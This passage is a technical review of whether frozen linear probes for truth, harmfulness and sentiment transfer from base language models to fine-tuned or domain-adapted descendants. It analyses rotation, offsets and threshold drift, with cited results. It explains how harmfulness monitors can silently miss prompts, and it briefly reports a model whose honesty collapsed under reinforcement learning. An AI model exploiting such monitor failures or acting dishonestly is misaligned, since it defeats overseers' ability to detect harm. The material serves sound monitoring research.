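where a, b and c are independent, a has variance 100, and b and c each have variance 1. The models share a, but training has replaced b with something unrelated. For large samples, CKA equals the sum of squared covariances between the coordinates of X and those of Y, divided by the same quantity for each model with itself (the geometric mean of the two). The only nonzero covariance between the models is that of a with itself, so the numerator is 100² = 10,000. The denominator is 100² + 1² = 10,001, and

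CKA = 10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999.

A frozen probe that read b now reads c, and its AUC is 0.5. CKA squares the variances, so a feature with a hundredth of another's variance has a ten-thousandth of its weight. If training replaced 53 such features instead of one, CKA would be 10,000 / 10,053, or 0.9947, which is Code Llama's score, even though those features would make up about a third of the total variance.

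Nothing suggests that Code Llama lost a third of its features in this way. But whether a statement is true probably accounts for much less of the variation in activations between prompts than topic and length do, so the truth direction could change a great deal with little effect on CKA.

Raw cosine similarity between activation vectors has a related weakness. Trained transformers often have a few residual-stream coordinates that are far larger than the rest. Suppose a prompt's vector is (50, 1) in the base model and (50, −1) in the adapted one. The cosine is 2,499 / 2,501, or 0.9992, but a probe on the second coordinate would now give the opposite answer. CKA avoids this problem when the large coordinate is the same for every prompt, because centring removes it. If the coordinate varies between prompts, it has the same effect as a in the example and dominates CKA too. Comparing the concept's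 direction in the two models avoids both problems.

### Code and biomedical training on Llama 3.1

Another way to compare two models is to join the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B and several descendants, cutting each model at layer 19 of 32. For each prompt, Zhou found the first token on which the base model and the descendant disagreed. The measure Y(U, L) is how strongly the combined model prefers the descendant's token over the base model's, with lower layers from U and upper layers from L. With B for the base model and D for the descendant, the quantity of interest is

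C = [Y(D, D) − Y(D, B)] − [Y(B, D) − Y(B, B)].

The first bracket is the effect of the descendant's upper layers on activations from its own lower layers, and the second is their effect on the base model's activations. If C is near zero, the upper layers work about equally well on either.

| Descendant | Kind of training | C on mixed prompts | C on prompts from its own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code adapter | continued pretraining | −0.002 | +0.027 |
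| Biomedical adapter | continued pretraining | +0.018 | +0.283 |
| OpenMath2 | fine-tuning on mathematics | −0.535 | −0.154 |
| Meta's Instruct model | instruction tuning | +1.570 | — |
| Tulu Final | instruction tuning | +2.202 | — |

Zhou trained the code and biomedical adapters as controls, using LoRA. On mixed prompts, the upper layers of these models did not depend on changes in the lower layers, whereas those of the instruction-tuned models depended on them heavily. This is mildly encouraging for reusing directions from the base model, because if the adapted upper layers still work with the base model's activations, they may also respond to a steering vector from the base model added at that depth. But the biomedical model's upper layers did depend on the lower-layer changes when the prompts were biomedical, so dependence can develop within the new field without appearing on ordinary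 text.

The adapters are a weak stand-in for Code Llama, though, because their training left the original weights frozen and reduced prediction loss on held-out text from their fields by less than 5%. C would also be near zero if the upper layers had barely changed, and Zhou does not give the two brackets separately for these adapters. OpenMath2's upper layers, however, had clearly learned something that did not rely on altered activations from below. On mathematical prompts, they raised the preference for OpenMath2's own token by 3.43 on the base model's activations and by 3.28 on OpenMath2's.

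Zhou also checked whether training had rotated the whole space, which CKA cannot detect. Fitting the best rotation between the models in each of five base and instruction-tuned pairs raised the average C only from 1.609 to 1.615. A global rotation therefore does not explain the results for instruction tuning, and there is no more reason to expect one after continued pretraining.

### A constant offset in the activations

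CKA subtracts each model's average activation, so it cannot detect a shift that is the same for every prompt. But if training adds a constant vector δ to the activations, every score from a frozen probe with weight vector w changes by w·δ. This can make the old cut-off inaccurate, but it doesn't change the AUC.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found shifts of this kind in models trained on very narrow material, such as synthetic documents about false baking facts. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations separately for each of the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to baking, the average difference decoded into words such as "culinary". Adding this difference to the activations also pushed the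 model's answers towards the subject it was fine-tuned on.

An AI agent that had this information and could send the models five prompts identified the broad training subject of 91% of the 33 models. An agent without the information could send fifty prompts and identified the subject for 39%.

Minder and colleagues attribute the offset to overfitting. The training documents all shared a subject, so the model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along the offset with the base model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tried. The loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, which suggests that the offset had made those two models worse at general prediction.

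Mixing in ordinary text removed most of the effect. With 40,000 training documents, adding 4,000 web texts made the traces much weaker, and adding 80,000 made the steered output close to that of an unaltered model. But the models also learned the intended false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

By that reasoning, BioMistral and Meditron should be more likely than Code Llama to show an offset, because their training data included little or no general text. But a corpus of biomedical papers is far more varied than thousands of documents repeating the same few claims, so any offset is probably weaker than in these experiments. Minder and colleagues found a fainter, partly detectable offset in vision-language models adapted to a specialist field, and little or none after broad chat training.

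The offset also tends to be less informative at later token positions, so it might affect short statements more than long prompts. If so, one correction to the cut-off would not suit both. To predict the effect on a probe, a researcher can average the difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text of the relevant length and take the dot product of that average with w.

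## Why a fixed probe can keep working after its direction rotates

A constant offset is only one of the ways in which training can change a frozen probe's scores. To follow them all at once, write the adapted model's activation for a text as

h′ = Ah + c + r

where h is the base model's activation for the same text at the same layer. The matrix A describes rotation and stretching, c is a shift that is the same for every text, and r is the remainder, which varies from text to text. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a reason to start from this form. They prove that if two models always produce identical outputs, an invertible map of the form Ah + c connects their final-layer activations, under mild technical conditions. Code Llama's outputs differ from Llama 2's, and most probes read middle layers, so here the form is an approximation and r could be large.

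The frozen probe's score on the adapted model is then

w·h′ + b = (Aᵀw)·h + w·c + w·r + b

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The first term shows that freezing the probe while the model changes is equivalent to keeping the old model and changing the probe's weights from w to Aᵀw. In the earlier toy model, A flips the sign of the second coordinate. The frozen w = (1, −1) therefore gives the scores that (1, 1) would give on the base model's vectors, which is why it doubled the effect of wording.

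Drift changes the probe's scores only through its component along w. Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so a shift or remainder could lie entirely within the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to w and leave every score unchanged.

### From class separation to AUC

Let Δ be the difference between the two class means in the adapted model, and let Σ be the covariance matrix that describes the spread within each class (the average, if the classes differ). Along w, the class means are w·Δ apart and the standard deviation within a class is √(wᵀΣw). Their ratio is the *class separation*:

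d′ = w·Δ / √(wᵀΣw)

To get the AUC, pick one positive and one negative text at random and subtract their scores. The difference has mean w·Δ and variance 2wᵀΣw. If the scores are Gaussian, the probability that it is above zero is

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.09. The Gaussian assumption is reasonable for language models. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, measured the skewness of probe scores within each class across many datasets, and 73% of the values were within 0.5 of zero, the value for a Gaussian.

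### Rotation when the classes are round

Suppose that both classes are equally large round clouds, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The best probe on the base model then points along the base model's class difference. If continued pretraining rotates that difference by an angle θ, the frozen w is at an angle θ to the new Δ, and

w·Δ = |w| |Δ| cos θ and √(wᵀΣw) = σ|w|

so d′ = (|Δ|/σ) cos θ. A refitted probe would point straight along Δ and reach |Δ|/σ. The frozen probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation available in the adapted model, as Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives. If that available separation is the same as before training, the frozen AUC changes as follows.

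| Rotation | Share of separation kept | AUC, starting from 0.93 | AUC, starting from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A small rotation barely lowers a fixed probe's AUC. The cosine is nearly flat around zero, so a 10° rotation reduces the separation between classes by only 1.5%, and an AUC near 1 changes little when separation falls slightly. Most of the drop in AUC comes beyond about 60°. Past 90°, the probe ranks the classes in reverse order.

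A concept's direction can also rotate without lowering the frozen probe's score. Suppose the class difference was (2.09, 0), in units of σ, and training adds a second component to make it (2.09, 1.21). The direction has rotated by 30°, but the class difference along w = (1, 0) is still 2.09, so the frozen probe still scores 0.93. A refitted probe would reach 0.96 by using both coordinates. The classes are now farther apart, and the frozen probe captures 87% of their new separation.

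### Why real classes depart from cos θ

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Take a base model with class difference (2.09, 0), a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and a probe w = (1, 0). Now rotate all the activations by 30°, which mixes the second coordinate into the first. The result depends on how much the second coordinate varied:

- With a standard deviation of 1, the classes are round and the frozen AUC is 0.90.
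- With a standard deviation of 3, the rotation brings in so much noise that the AUC falls to 0.77, as low as after a 60° rotation of round classes.
- With a standard deviation of ⅓, the spread along w shrinks almost as much as the class difference does, and the AUC stays at 0.93.

A refitted probe scores 0.93 in all three cases, since a rotation of the whole space destroys no information.

The exact replacement for cos θ weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. The best linear probe on the adapted model is w* = Σ⁻¹Δ, known as Fisher's discriminant, and the share of the separation that the frozen probe keeps is

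wᵀΣw* / √(wᵀΣw · w*ᵀΣw*)

When the classes vary equally in every direction, the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine. To test how much the weighting matters, Ying and colleagues compared probes trained on different datasets within the same model. Their version of the formula uses the total covariance, which includes the gap between the classes. It explained at least 93% of the variation in how well a probe worked on another dataset, while the ordinary cosine explained 6–72%, depending on the model, layer and kind of concept.

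These tests kept the model fixed, but the same algebra applies to a base model and its descendant. In Tsatsos's distilled models, the frozen probes kept more separation than cos θ on average, while in the instruction-tuned models some kept more and others less. The angle alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a probe has failed. In the most extreme case, the toy model, the frozen probe failed even though the difference of means did not rotate.

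### Rescaling, shifts, new variance and loss

Scaling every activation by the same factor scales w·Δ and the spread equally, so d′ and AUC stay the same, as they do after a constant shift. Either change can still make the old threshold wrong.

New variance along w lowers the AUC. It arises when the remainder r differs between texts for reasons unrelated to the concept. For instance, a model trained on code might start to represent whether a sentence resembles a code comment, partly along the old truth direction. If the new variance equals the old, the spread grows by a factor of √2 and an AUC of 0.93 falls to 0.85. If other coordinates also carry the new variation, a refitted probe can use them to subtract it and recover the lost AUC, as the refitted probe in the toy model did with wording.

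The concept is lost, at least in linear form, when Δ shrinks to zero relative to the spread in every direction. Frozen and refitted probes then both score 0.5. After a 90° rotation, the frozen probe also scores 0.5 but a refitted one can still score 0.93, so a frozen probe's failure cannot show that the adapted model has stopped representing the concept. Duan's refitted probes succeeded after LoRA fine-tuning, which suggests that the concept remained but its direction drifted.

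### The ranking can survive while the threshold fails

If a probe's AUC is 0.93 and its scores are measured in standard deviations above the average negative text, the average positive text scores 2.09. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of the negative texts and about 67% of the positive texts.

If training lowers every text's score by one standard deviation, the ranking doesn't change and the AUC is still 0.93. But the old threshold now catches only 29% of the positives and flags 0.4% of the negatives. If the scores rise by the same amount instead, it catches 93% of the positives and flags 26% of the negatives.

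The same upward shift increases the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. It multiplies a 5% rate by about five and a 1% rate by about nine. Shire and Kim saw the same pattern when they moved a probe from Mistral 7B to its Instruct version. The false-positive rate grew 17-fold with a threshold set for 1% and fivefold with one set for 5%.

They also found a case much like the downward shift. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct, the share of harmful prompts that the frozen probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973. This update raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to 1,000,000, as Code Llama's long-file stage did, and removed a limit on how far back attention could reach. The underlying base models differ in the same settings, but the false-positive rate at the chosen layer barely changed between them. The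 new position encoding therefore doesn't necessarily make a threshold fail, though it may have contributed to the drop in the Instruct models.

A shift in the average activation can raise a probe's false positive rate even when the shift is almost perpendicular to the probe. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA, once on general instructions and once on safety data, and measured how far the average activation for harmless prompts moved, in units of one standard deviation in each coordinate. After 25 steps, it had moved 29 units in the general model and 51 in the safety model. The cosine between the shift and the probe direction was −0.001 for the general model and 0.041 for the safety model, so the movement along the probe was about −0.04 and 2.1 units. In the worst layer, the frozen threshold flagged harmless prompts at 1.6 times the intended rate in the general model and 21 times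 in the safety model.

For comparison, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of 0.012 with the probe. There is no obvious reason for training on code to push activations towards harmfulness, but continued pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens could shift them far enough to noticeably change the probe's scores even at such a small cosine.

In practice, the spread of the scores changes too. Shire and Kim calculated the change in the false-positive rate using only the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, compared with 73% when they used the mean alone. Both calculations require scores measured after the update, so they can help explain the failures but could not have been used to predict them.

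Whether a new threshold restores most of a probe's lost accuracy depends on what has changed. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, applied known distortions to synthetic data. A large shift left the AUC at 0.80 but cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55%, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the loss. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered the AUC, and a new threshold recovered only 17–37% of the lost accuracy.

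Plotting each text's new score against its old one helps distinguish these cases without labels. After a pure shift, the points lie on a line of slope 1. When Varshney reduced the signal to 0.6 of its strength, the slope fell to 0.69.

### Measuring an angle

The angle between two directions is meaningful only if both use the same coordinates. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe, which changes the probe's weights. Suppose the probes for the base and adapted models both have standardised weights (1, 1), and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 except the second coordinate in the adapted model, which has a standard deviation of 4. For raw activations, the weights are (1, 1) in the base model and (1, 0.25) in the adapted model. These are 31° apart, although the standardised weights are identical.

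Without scaling, the cosine between directions can depend heavily on which prompts are held out. In one of Tsatsos's model families, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 because a few very large coordinates dominated it. Dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations gave much steadier results.

The two directions must also come from the same method, because different methods can give different directions even without drift. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.85 (about 32°) between the difference of means and the probe weights within a single model, although both separated the classes almost perfectly.

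Even with matching coordinates and methods, a finite set of texts gives a noisy direction. The check is to refit it on resampled data and see how far it moves. Suppose a researcher splits n texts per class in half and computes the difference of means on each half. For round classes, Varshney gives the expected cosine between the two results as approximately

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/p

where p is the number of coordinates and ρ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. The noise is spread over all p coordinates, so it can swamp a modest class difference. In the worked example, ρ is 2.09. With 500 texts per class and 4,096 coordinates, the expected cosine is only 0.12, so the two halves would disagree by 83° with no change to the model.

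Contrasts in real models can be much clearer than that. Varshney measured ρ at 33 to 61 for the contrast between harmful and everyday requests in a small Qwen2.5 chat model. With 256 requests per class, these values give a noise floor of about 6–12°, though the floor will be higher for subtler concepts.

Directions fitted on the same texts in two models share much of their sampling error, so the split-half angle, the angle between directions fitted on separate halves of the data, is a cautious standard for comparing them. Varshney measures it in the changed model because directions there may be noisier than in the original. After compression to 4 bits, the refusal direction had rotated by 15°, while the split-half angle in the compressed model was about 11°. The difference between the two angles was more than twice the variation between random splits, so Varshney counts the rotation as real.

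*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) resamples 32 pairs of training texts 200 times and calls a direction stable if the refitted probes have an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37°, so a direction that passes this test could still be too noisy to reveal a 30° rotation.

The table applies each kind of drift to the worked example with round classes. Before any drift, the probe has an AUC of 0.93, and its threshold flags 5% of negatives and 67% of positives. The average negative score stays fixed in every row except the one for the shift.

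| Drift | Frozen AUC | Refitted AUC | Negatives and positives flagged at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 30° | 0.90 | 0.93 | 5% and 56% |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.50 | 0.93 | 5% and 5% |
| All activations scaled up by half | 0.93 | 0.93 | 14% and 84% |
| Constant shift, one standard deviation down | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.4% and 29% |
| Variance along w doubled | 0.85 | 0.85, or up to 0.93 if other coordinates carry the new variation | 12% and 62% |
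| Concept lost in every direction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5% and 5% |

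## Frozen truth, harmfulness and sentiment probes on descendant models

Geometrically, a frozen probe can survive a moderate rotation, but only a test can show whether it still works in a particular model. Nobody seems to have published a test of a frozen truth, harmfulness or sentiment probe on Code Llama, Llemma, Meditron or BioMistral. This is less certain for Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math. The closest evidence comes from other descendants: a version of Llama 2 trained further on Chinese text, reasoning models trained on a stronger model's outputs, and ordinary chat models.

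### Truth

Before settling on CKA, Zhang and colleagues tried using a frozen classifier to recognise descendants of Llama 2. They joined each TruthfulQA question to true and false answers, recorded Llama 2's activations on the resulting texts, and trained classifiers on the activations from four-fifths of the texts. They then ran the remaining texts through other models and applied the classifiers unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of the linear classifiers, each applied at the layer it was trained on.

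| Model | 7B, layer 18 | 7B, layer 24 | 7B, layer 30 | 13B, layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Four unrelated models | 0.45–0.51 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.43–0.53 |

Chinese-Llama-2 is the closest case to Code Llama because its developers also used continued pretraining, on about 13 billion tokens. The frozen classifier lost 3 to 7 points of accuracy on it but was still far more accurate than on unrelated models. The published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 636 texts, in which case the drop at layer 18 would amount to 27 more mistakes. The exact loss is uncertain because a test set of that size gives each accuracy a sampling error of about 1.6 points.

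Moving the layer-18 classifier to layer 30 of Llama 2 itself lowered its accuracy from 0.80 to 0.67. That drop was about three times as large as the one caused by the training on Chinese text.

These classifier results don't include Code Llama or Llemma, although Zhang and colleagues included both in their CKA comparison and the 7B models' activations have the right number of dimensions for the classifiers. Code Llama trained on nearly forty times as many new tokens as Chinese-Llama-2, so we can't assume its accuracy would fall by a similar amount. The cause of Chinese-Llama-2's drop is also unknown. Accuracy depends on the cut-off as well as the ranking, and without a refitted probe we can't tell whether the direction rotated or the model became worse at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

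The classifier may be detecting wording rather than truth. True answers in TruthfulQA often deny a popular belief, so words such as "no" and "nothing" might identify many of them. Zhang and colleagues did not report how well a classifier given only the text would do. The chance-level results on unrelated models don't rule this out, because a probe for wording would also fail on those models, whose coordinates have no relation to Llama 2's.

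In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that wording gives away the labels in many public safety datasets. A word-count classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.70 on all 14 datasets where they could run it, which did not include TruthfulQA. They therefore wrote their own truth dataset as pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as which branch of the military a named person served in.

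Wu and Wei used these pairs to follow OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from different points in pretraining. They report probe error as 1 minus the AUC. With a million labels, the error for the 7B model was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps, 0.151 at the end of the first pretraining stage, 0.105 at the end of the second and 0.111 in the released base model. For the 32B model, the error fell from 0.103 at the end of the first stage to 0.072 in the released base model.

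The second stage resembles continued pretraining because it starts from a finished first stage, though it was meant to produce a better general model rather than a specialist. Truth became easier to detect during this stage, but Wu and Wei trained a new probe at every checkpoint and chose the layer again each time. A new probe can do well however far the direction has rotated, so their result covers refitted probes but doesn't show whether a frozen probe would still work.

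*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) compares the two kinds of probe, but after reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for answers a program could check. The probe detects whether an answer can be derived from the problem, which is a narrower property than truth. On the simpler of two kinds of problem, it was 99% accurate on the base model. In ten runs where the trained model's honesty collapsed, the frozen probe still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the old cut-off failed badly, because underivable problems had average scores between +2 and +13, on the "derivable" side. Derivable problems averaged +22 to +27.

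*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) describes a coarser kind of inheritance, at the level of attention heads rather than directions. It scores each head in a base model for truthfulness and reuses the scores in instruction-tuned and vision-language descendants. Researchers can use these scores to choose which heads to examine in a descendant. The method does not test whether a base-model direction survives, because a head can keep its role while writing its output along a different direction.

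### Harmfulness

Tsatsos provides the most complete test of a frozen probe on descendants that have changed substantially. The four base models are Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has two successors in the study, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by *distillation*. Distillation here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples that DeepSeek curated with its larger model R1.

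Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which the same alarming words occur in both classes. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, while "How can I kill a person?" is not. Each probe was a logistic regression on the residual stream, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Both models received the prompts without chat formatting, so they processed identical tokens.

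Tsatsos also paired each safe type of prompt with its unsafe counterpart, giving eight groups. He trained the probe on seven groups and scored it on the eighth, in rotation, so it could not do well just by fitting patterns specific to one alarming word. The table averages the results over the eight groups. "Share kept" is the frozen probe's class separation as a fraction of the refitted probe's.

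| Base model and its AUC | Successor | Frozen AUC | Refitted AUC | Rotation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.878 | distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 98% |
| | chat | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.908 | distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 88% |
| | chat | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 0.899 | distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 92% |
| | chat | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° | 88% |
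| Qwen2.5-32B, 0.931 | distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 95% |
| | chat | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° | 99% |

Replacing the model changed the frozen probe's AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the difference between the safe and unsafe means rotated by 17° to 35°. Tsatsos also tested the difference of means at every layer, and the largest drop in AUC was 0.030, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the result. The study is small, though, with a margin of error of about 0.04 for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math, so it could have missed a modest drop.

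Tsatsos then tried prompts from another source, OR-Bench, using 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign. The base probes did much worse on these, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84, but moving them to a successor model again changed the AUC only slightly, by between −0.015 and +0.053.

#### Why the rotation did so little damage

Part of the explanation is that the successors separated the two classes better than their base models did. In all eight cases, a refitted probe on the successor scored higher than the original probe had on the base. In Qwen2.5-32B's distilled successor, this offset a 30.5° rotation. The refitted probe has an AUC of 0.958. If the frozen probe had kept only cos 30.5°, or 86%, of that separation, its AUC would have been 0.932, about what it scored on the base model. It actually kept 95% and scored 0.942.

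Wu and Wei found a similar improvement for truth. At all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a new probe on the chat model had between 60% and 87% of the error of a probe on the base model. General post-training seems to make both concepts easier to detect with a new probe.

Continued pretraining on code or medicine might not improve the separation between harmful and harmless requests. If Code Llama separated them only as well as Llama 2 does, and the direction had rotated by 33°, a frozen probe's AUC would fall from 0.90 to about 0.86 under the simple cosine rule. Weaker separation would lower it further. Tsatsos's results are therefore good evidence that a probe can still work after a 30° rotation, but weaker evidence that its AUC will stay flat on a specialist model.

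The size of the rotation was also a poor predictor of the change in AUC. The four largest rotations in the table came with small losses and a small gain, and the two 17° rotations with gains of 0.027 and 0.006.

To check whether distillation had moved the harmfulness direction in particular, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of the labels recorded which half of the eight prompt groups a prompt belonged to, with one label for each way to split the groups into two equal halves. The other three recorded whether the prompt starts with "How", whether it has a capitalised word after the first, and whether it is longer than the median.

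The harmfulness direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group splits in three families, and slightly less in the Qwen2.5-Math family. The margins were only about 0.01 in cosine, and the direction for prompt length rotated more than the harmfulness direction in every family. Distillation thus seems to have rotated directions in general by 30° to 35°. The same controls would be useful for Code Llama. If its harmfulness direction rotated much more than the controls, that would suggest that code training had affected this concept specifically.

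#### What the probe was reading

The best text-only classifier reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the base probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, and the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At its default cut-off, the probe flagged 29–42% of the benign but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models. So the probe responds to the appearance of harm as well as to harm itself, and the frozen cut-off produced more false alarms after distillation even though the AUC was steady.

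#### Qwen2.5-Math as the starting point

Qwen2.5-Math, one of Tsatsos's four base models, had already been adapted to mathematics when Tsatsos fitted its probe. The frozen results for this family therefore show that a probe can transfer from a mathematical model to its successors, but not whether a probe from the general Qwen2.5-7B would have worked on Qwen2.5-Math.

The evidence on refitted probes covers one domain-adapted model, Qwen2.5-Math. A probe trained on this model scored 0.878 on XSTest and 0.747 on OR-Bench, higher than the text-only classifier on both, so harmfulness was still linearly readable after the mathematical training. The OR-Bench score was also higher than those for Llama-3.1-8B (0.669) and Qwen2.5-14B (0.702), though differences between model families make this comparison rough.

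A researcher could run the missing test with little compute by fitting the same probe on Qwen2.5-7B and applying it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the 450 XSTest prompts. Poor transfer would be harder to interpret than good transfer, because it is uncertain which checkpoint Alibaba started from and the two models might have diverged from a shared ancestor.

### Sentiment

There seems to be no published test of a frozen sentiment probe on a model adapted to any field, including finance and medicine. The nearest case is *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026), which uses FinBERT, a version of the older language model BERT trained further on financial text. "Frozen" in the paper's subtitle refers to FinBERT's weights, which stay fixed while a small classifier is trained on top of them. That classifier is a refitted probe, in the terms used for Code Llama.

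Without domain adaptation, FinBERT scored 0.902 on financial sentiment, the best such result in the study. The evaluation set had only 93 examples, so a difference of a few points could be chance. The result suggests that sentiment about companies and markets is easy to read from a model trained on financial text. It doesn't show whether a sentiment classifier fitted on the original BERT would still work on FinBERT.

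Sentiment would be a good concept for a first test on Code Llama. Tigges and colleagues got almost the same direction from both fitting methods in an early layer of a small model, so comparing sentiment directions may depend less on the choice of method than comparing truth directions does. The templated film reviews they used contain no code and need no expert labels. Fitting the direction on Llama 2 7B and testing it on Code Llama 7B would require a few hundred short texts and no further training of either model.

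### Where in the prompt the probe reads

A descendant's activations may differ from its base model's more at some token positions than at others. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether German texts of known origin were written by a person or an AI. Some probes used the average activation over the text's tokens, while others used the activation at the last token of the prompt, after the question, where the model forms its answer.

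Laubrock trained each probe on one version of a model, tested it on the other, in both directions, and measured the loss in class separation (d′). At the text positions, the average loss was at most 0.15 at every depth. At the last position, it grew to between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. A loss of 0.15 would lower a probe's AUC from 0.93 to 0.91, a loss of 0.7 would lower it to 0.84, and a loss of 1.9 would lower it to 0.55.

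The contrast is probably real, but two details of the method make the transferred probes look better. First, many probes at the text positions were nearly perfect, so a loss would be hard to detect. On the short chat messages, where the test was harder, the largest loss at these positions was still only 0.16. Second, Laubrock standardised each model's activations with that model's own averages and standard deviations. This corrects for shifts and changes of scale before the probe is applied, so the test concerns only direction. A strictly frozen probe would not get this correction and could do worse, particularly at its old cut-off.

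Laubrock recorded only the last position for true and false statements and for genuine and fake hotel reviews. The losses at that position were mostly between 0.5 and 1.1 in the upper layers. Without probes at the text positions, these two tasks cannot confirm the contrast, but they show that the loss at the answer position is not limited to judging authorship.

Laubrock helps explain the difference by swapping activations at selected positions between the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models, in both directions. From about the middle of the network upward, swapping activations at the positions after the text transferred the change in the model's judgements, while swapping those within the text had almost no effect. Instruction tuning had mainly changed how the model used information from the text. In the lower layers of one model, though, swapping activations within the text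 also transferred part of the change.

Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the request, with no question or chat formatting after them, so those probes are closer to Laubrock's text positions. A probe that reads the last formatting token of a chat prompt might not survive as well. Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness direction in the request, which is a separate reason to read harmfulness there.

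Text positions may not also be the safer choice after continued pretraining. Instruction tuning usually computes the loss only on response tokens, so it is less likely to change what the model computes at text positions. Continued pretraining computes the loss on every token, which could change how the model represents the text itself. Only a test at both positions would show whether the contrast between them remains.

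### Separating a changed model from changed text

People will mostly use Code Llama on programming requests, which differ from the everyday text behind most probes. If an old probe fails there, the cause may be the requests rather than the code training. Laubrock applied a probe fitted on newspaper articles to short chat messages within the same model. In two Gemma 3 models, it ranked the messages in the wrong order (median d′ of about −0.46, or an AUC of about 0.37). Tsatsos's probes lost 0.09 to 0.24 AUC when they moved from XSTest to OR-Bench on an unchanged base model, whereas changing the model shifted AUC by at most 0.053.

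A two-by-two comparison can separate the two causes. The researcher fits a harmfulness probe and its cut-off on Llama 2, then applies them to everyday and programming requests in both Llama 2 and Code Llama. The programming set includes harmless prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?". Suppose the probe flags these shares of harmless requests (the figures are invented).

| Model | Everyday requests | Programming requests |
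|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5% | 30% |
| Code Llama | 6% | 12% |

Code training reduced the probe's false-positive rate on programming requests from 30% on Llama 2 to 12% on Code Llama. The probe presumably flagged these harmless requests because of words like "kill". On everyday requests, the rate was 5% on Llama 2 and almost the same on Code Llama. Comparing only Llama 2's 5% on everyday requests with Code Llama's 12% on programming requests would wrongly suggest that code training had damaged the probe.

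Let F(M, T) be the share that the probe flags in model M on text T, with B for the base model, A for the adapted one, G for general text and D for text from the new field. The effect of adaptation that is specific to the new field is

I = [F(A, D) − F(A, G)] − [F(B, D) − F(B, G)].

Here the difference between the two changes in false-positive rate is (12 − 6) − (30 − 5) = −19 percentage points. A value near zero would mean that adaptation had changed the rate by about the same amount on both kinds of text. This difference is worth measuring because the upper layers of Zhou's biomedical adapter depended on changes in the lower layers mainly when the prompts were biomedical.

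The same design works for the other two concepts. A truth probe fitted on statements about cities may misclassify statements about Python in Llama 2, before any further training on code. A sentiment probe fitted on film reviews may misclassify "the biopsy was positive" in Mistral 7B Instruct as well as in BioMistral, because "positive" has a different meaning in medical results.

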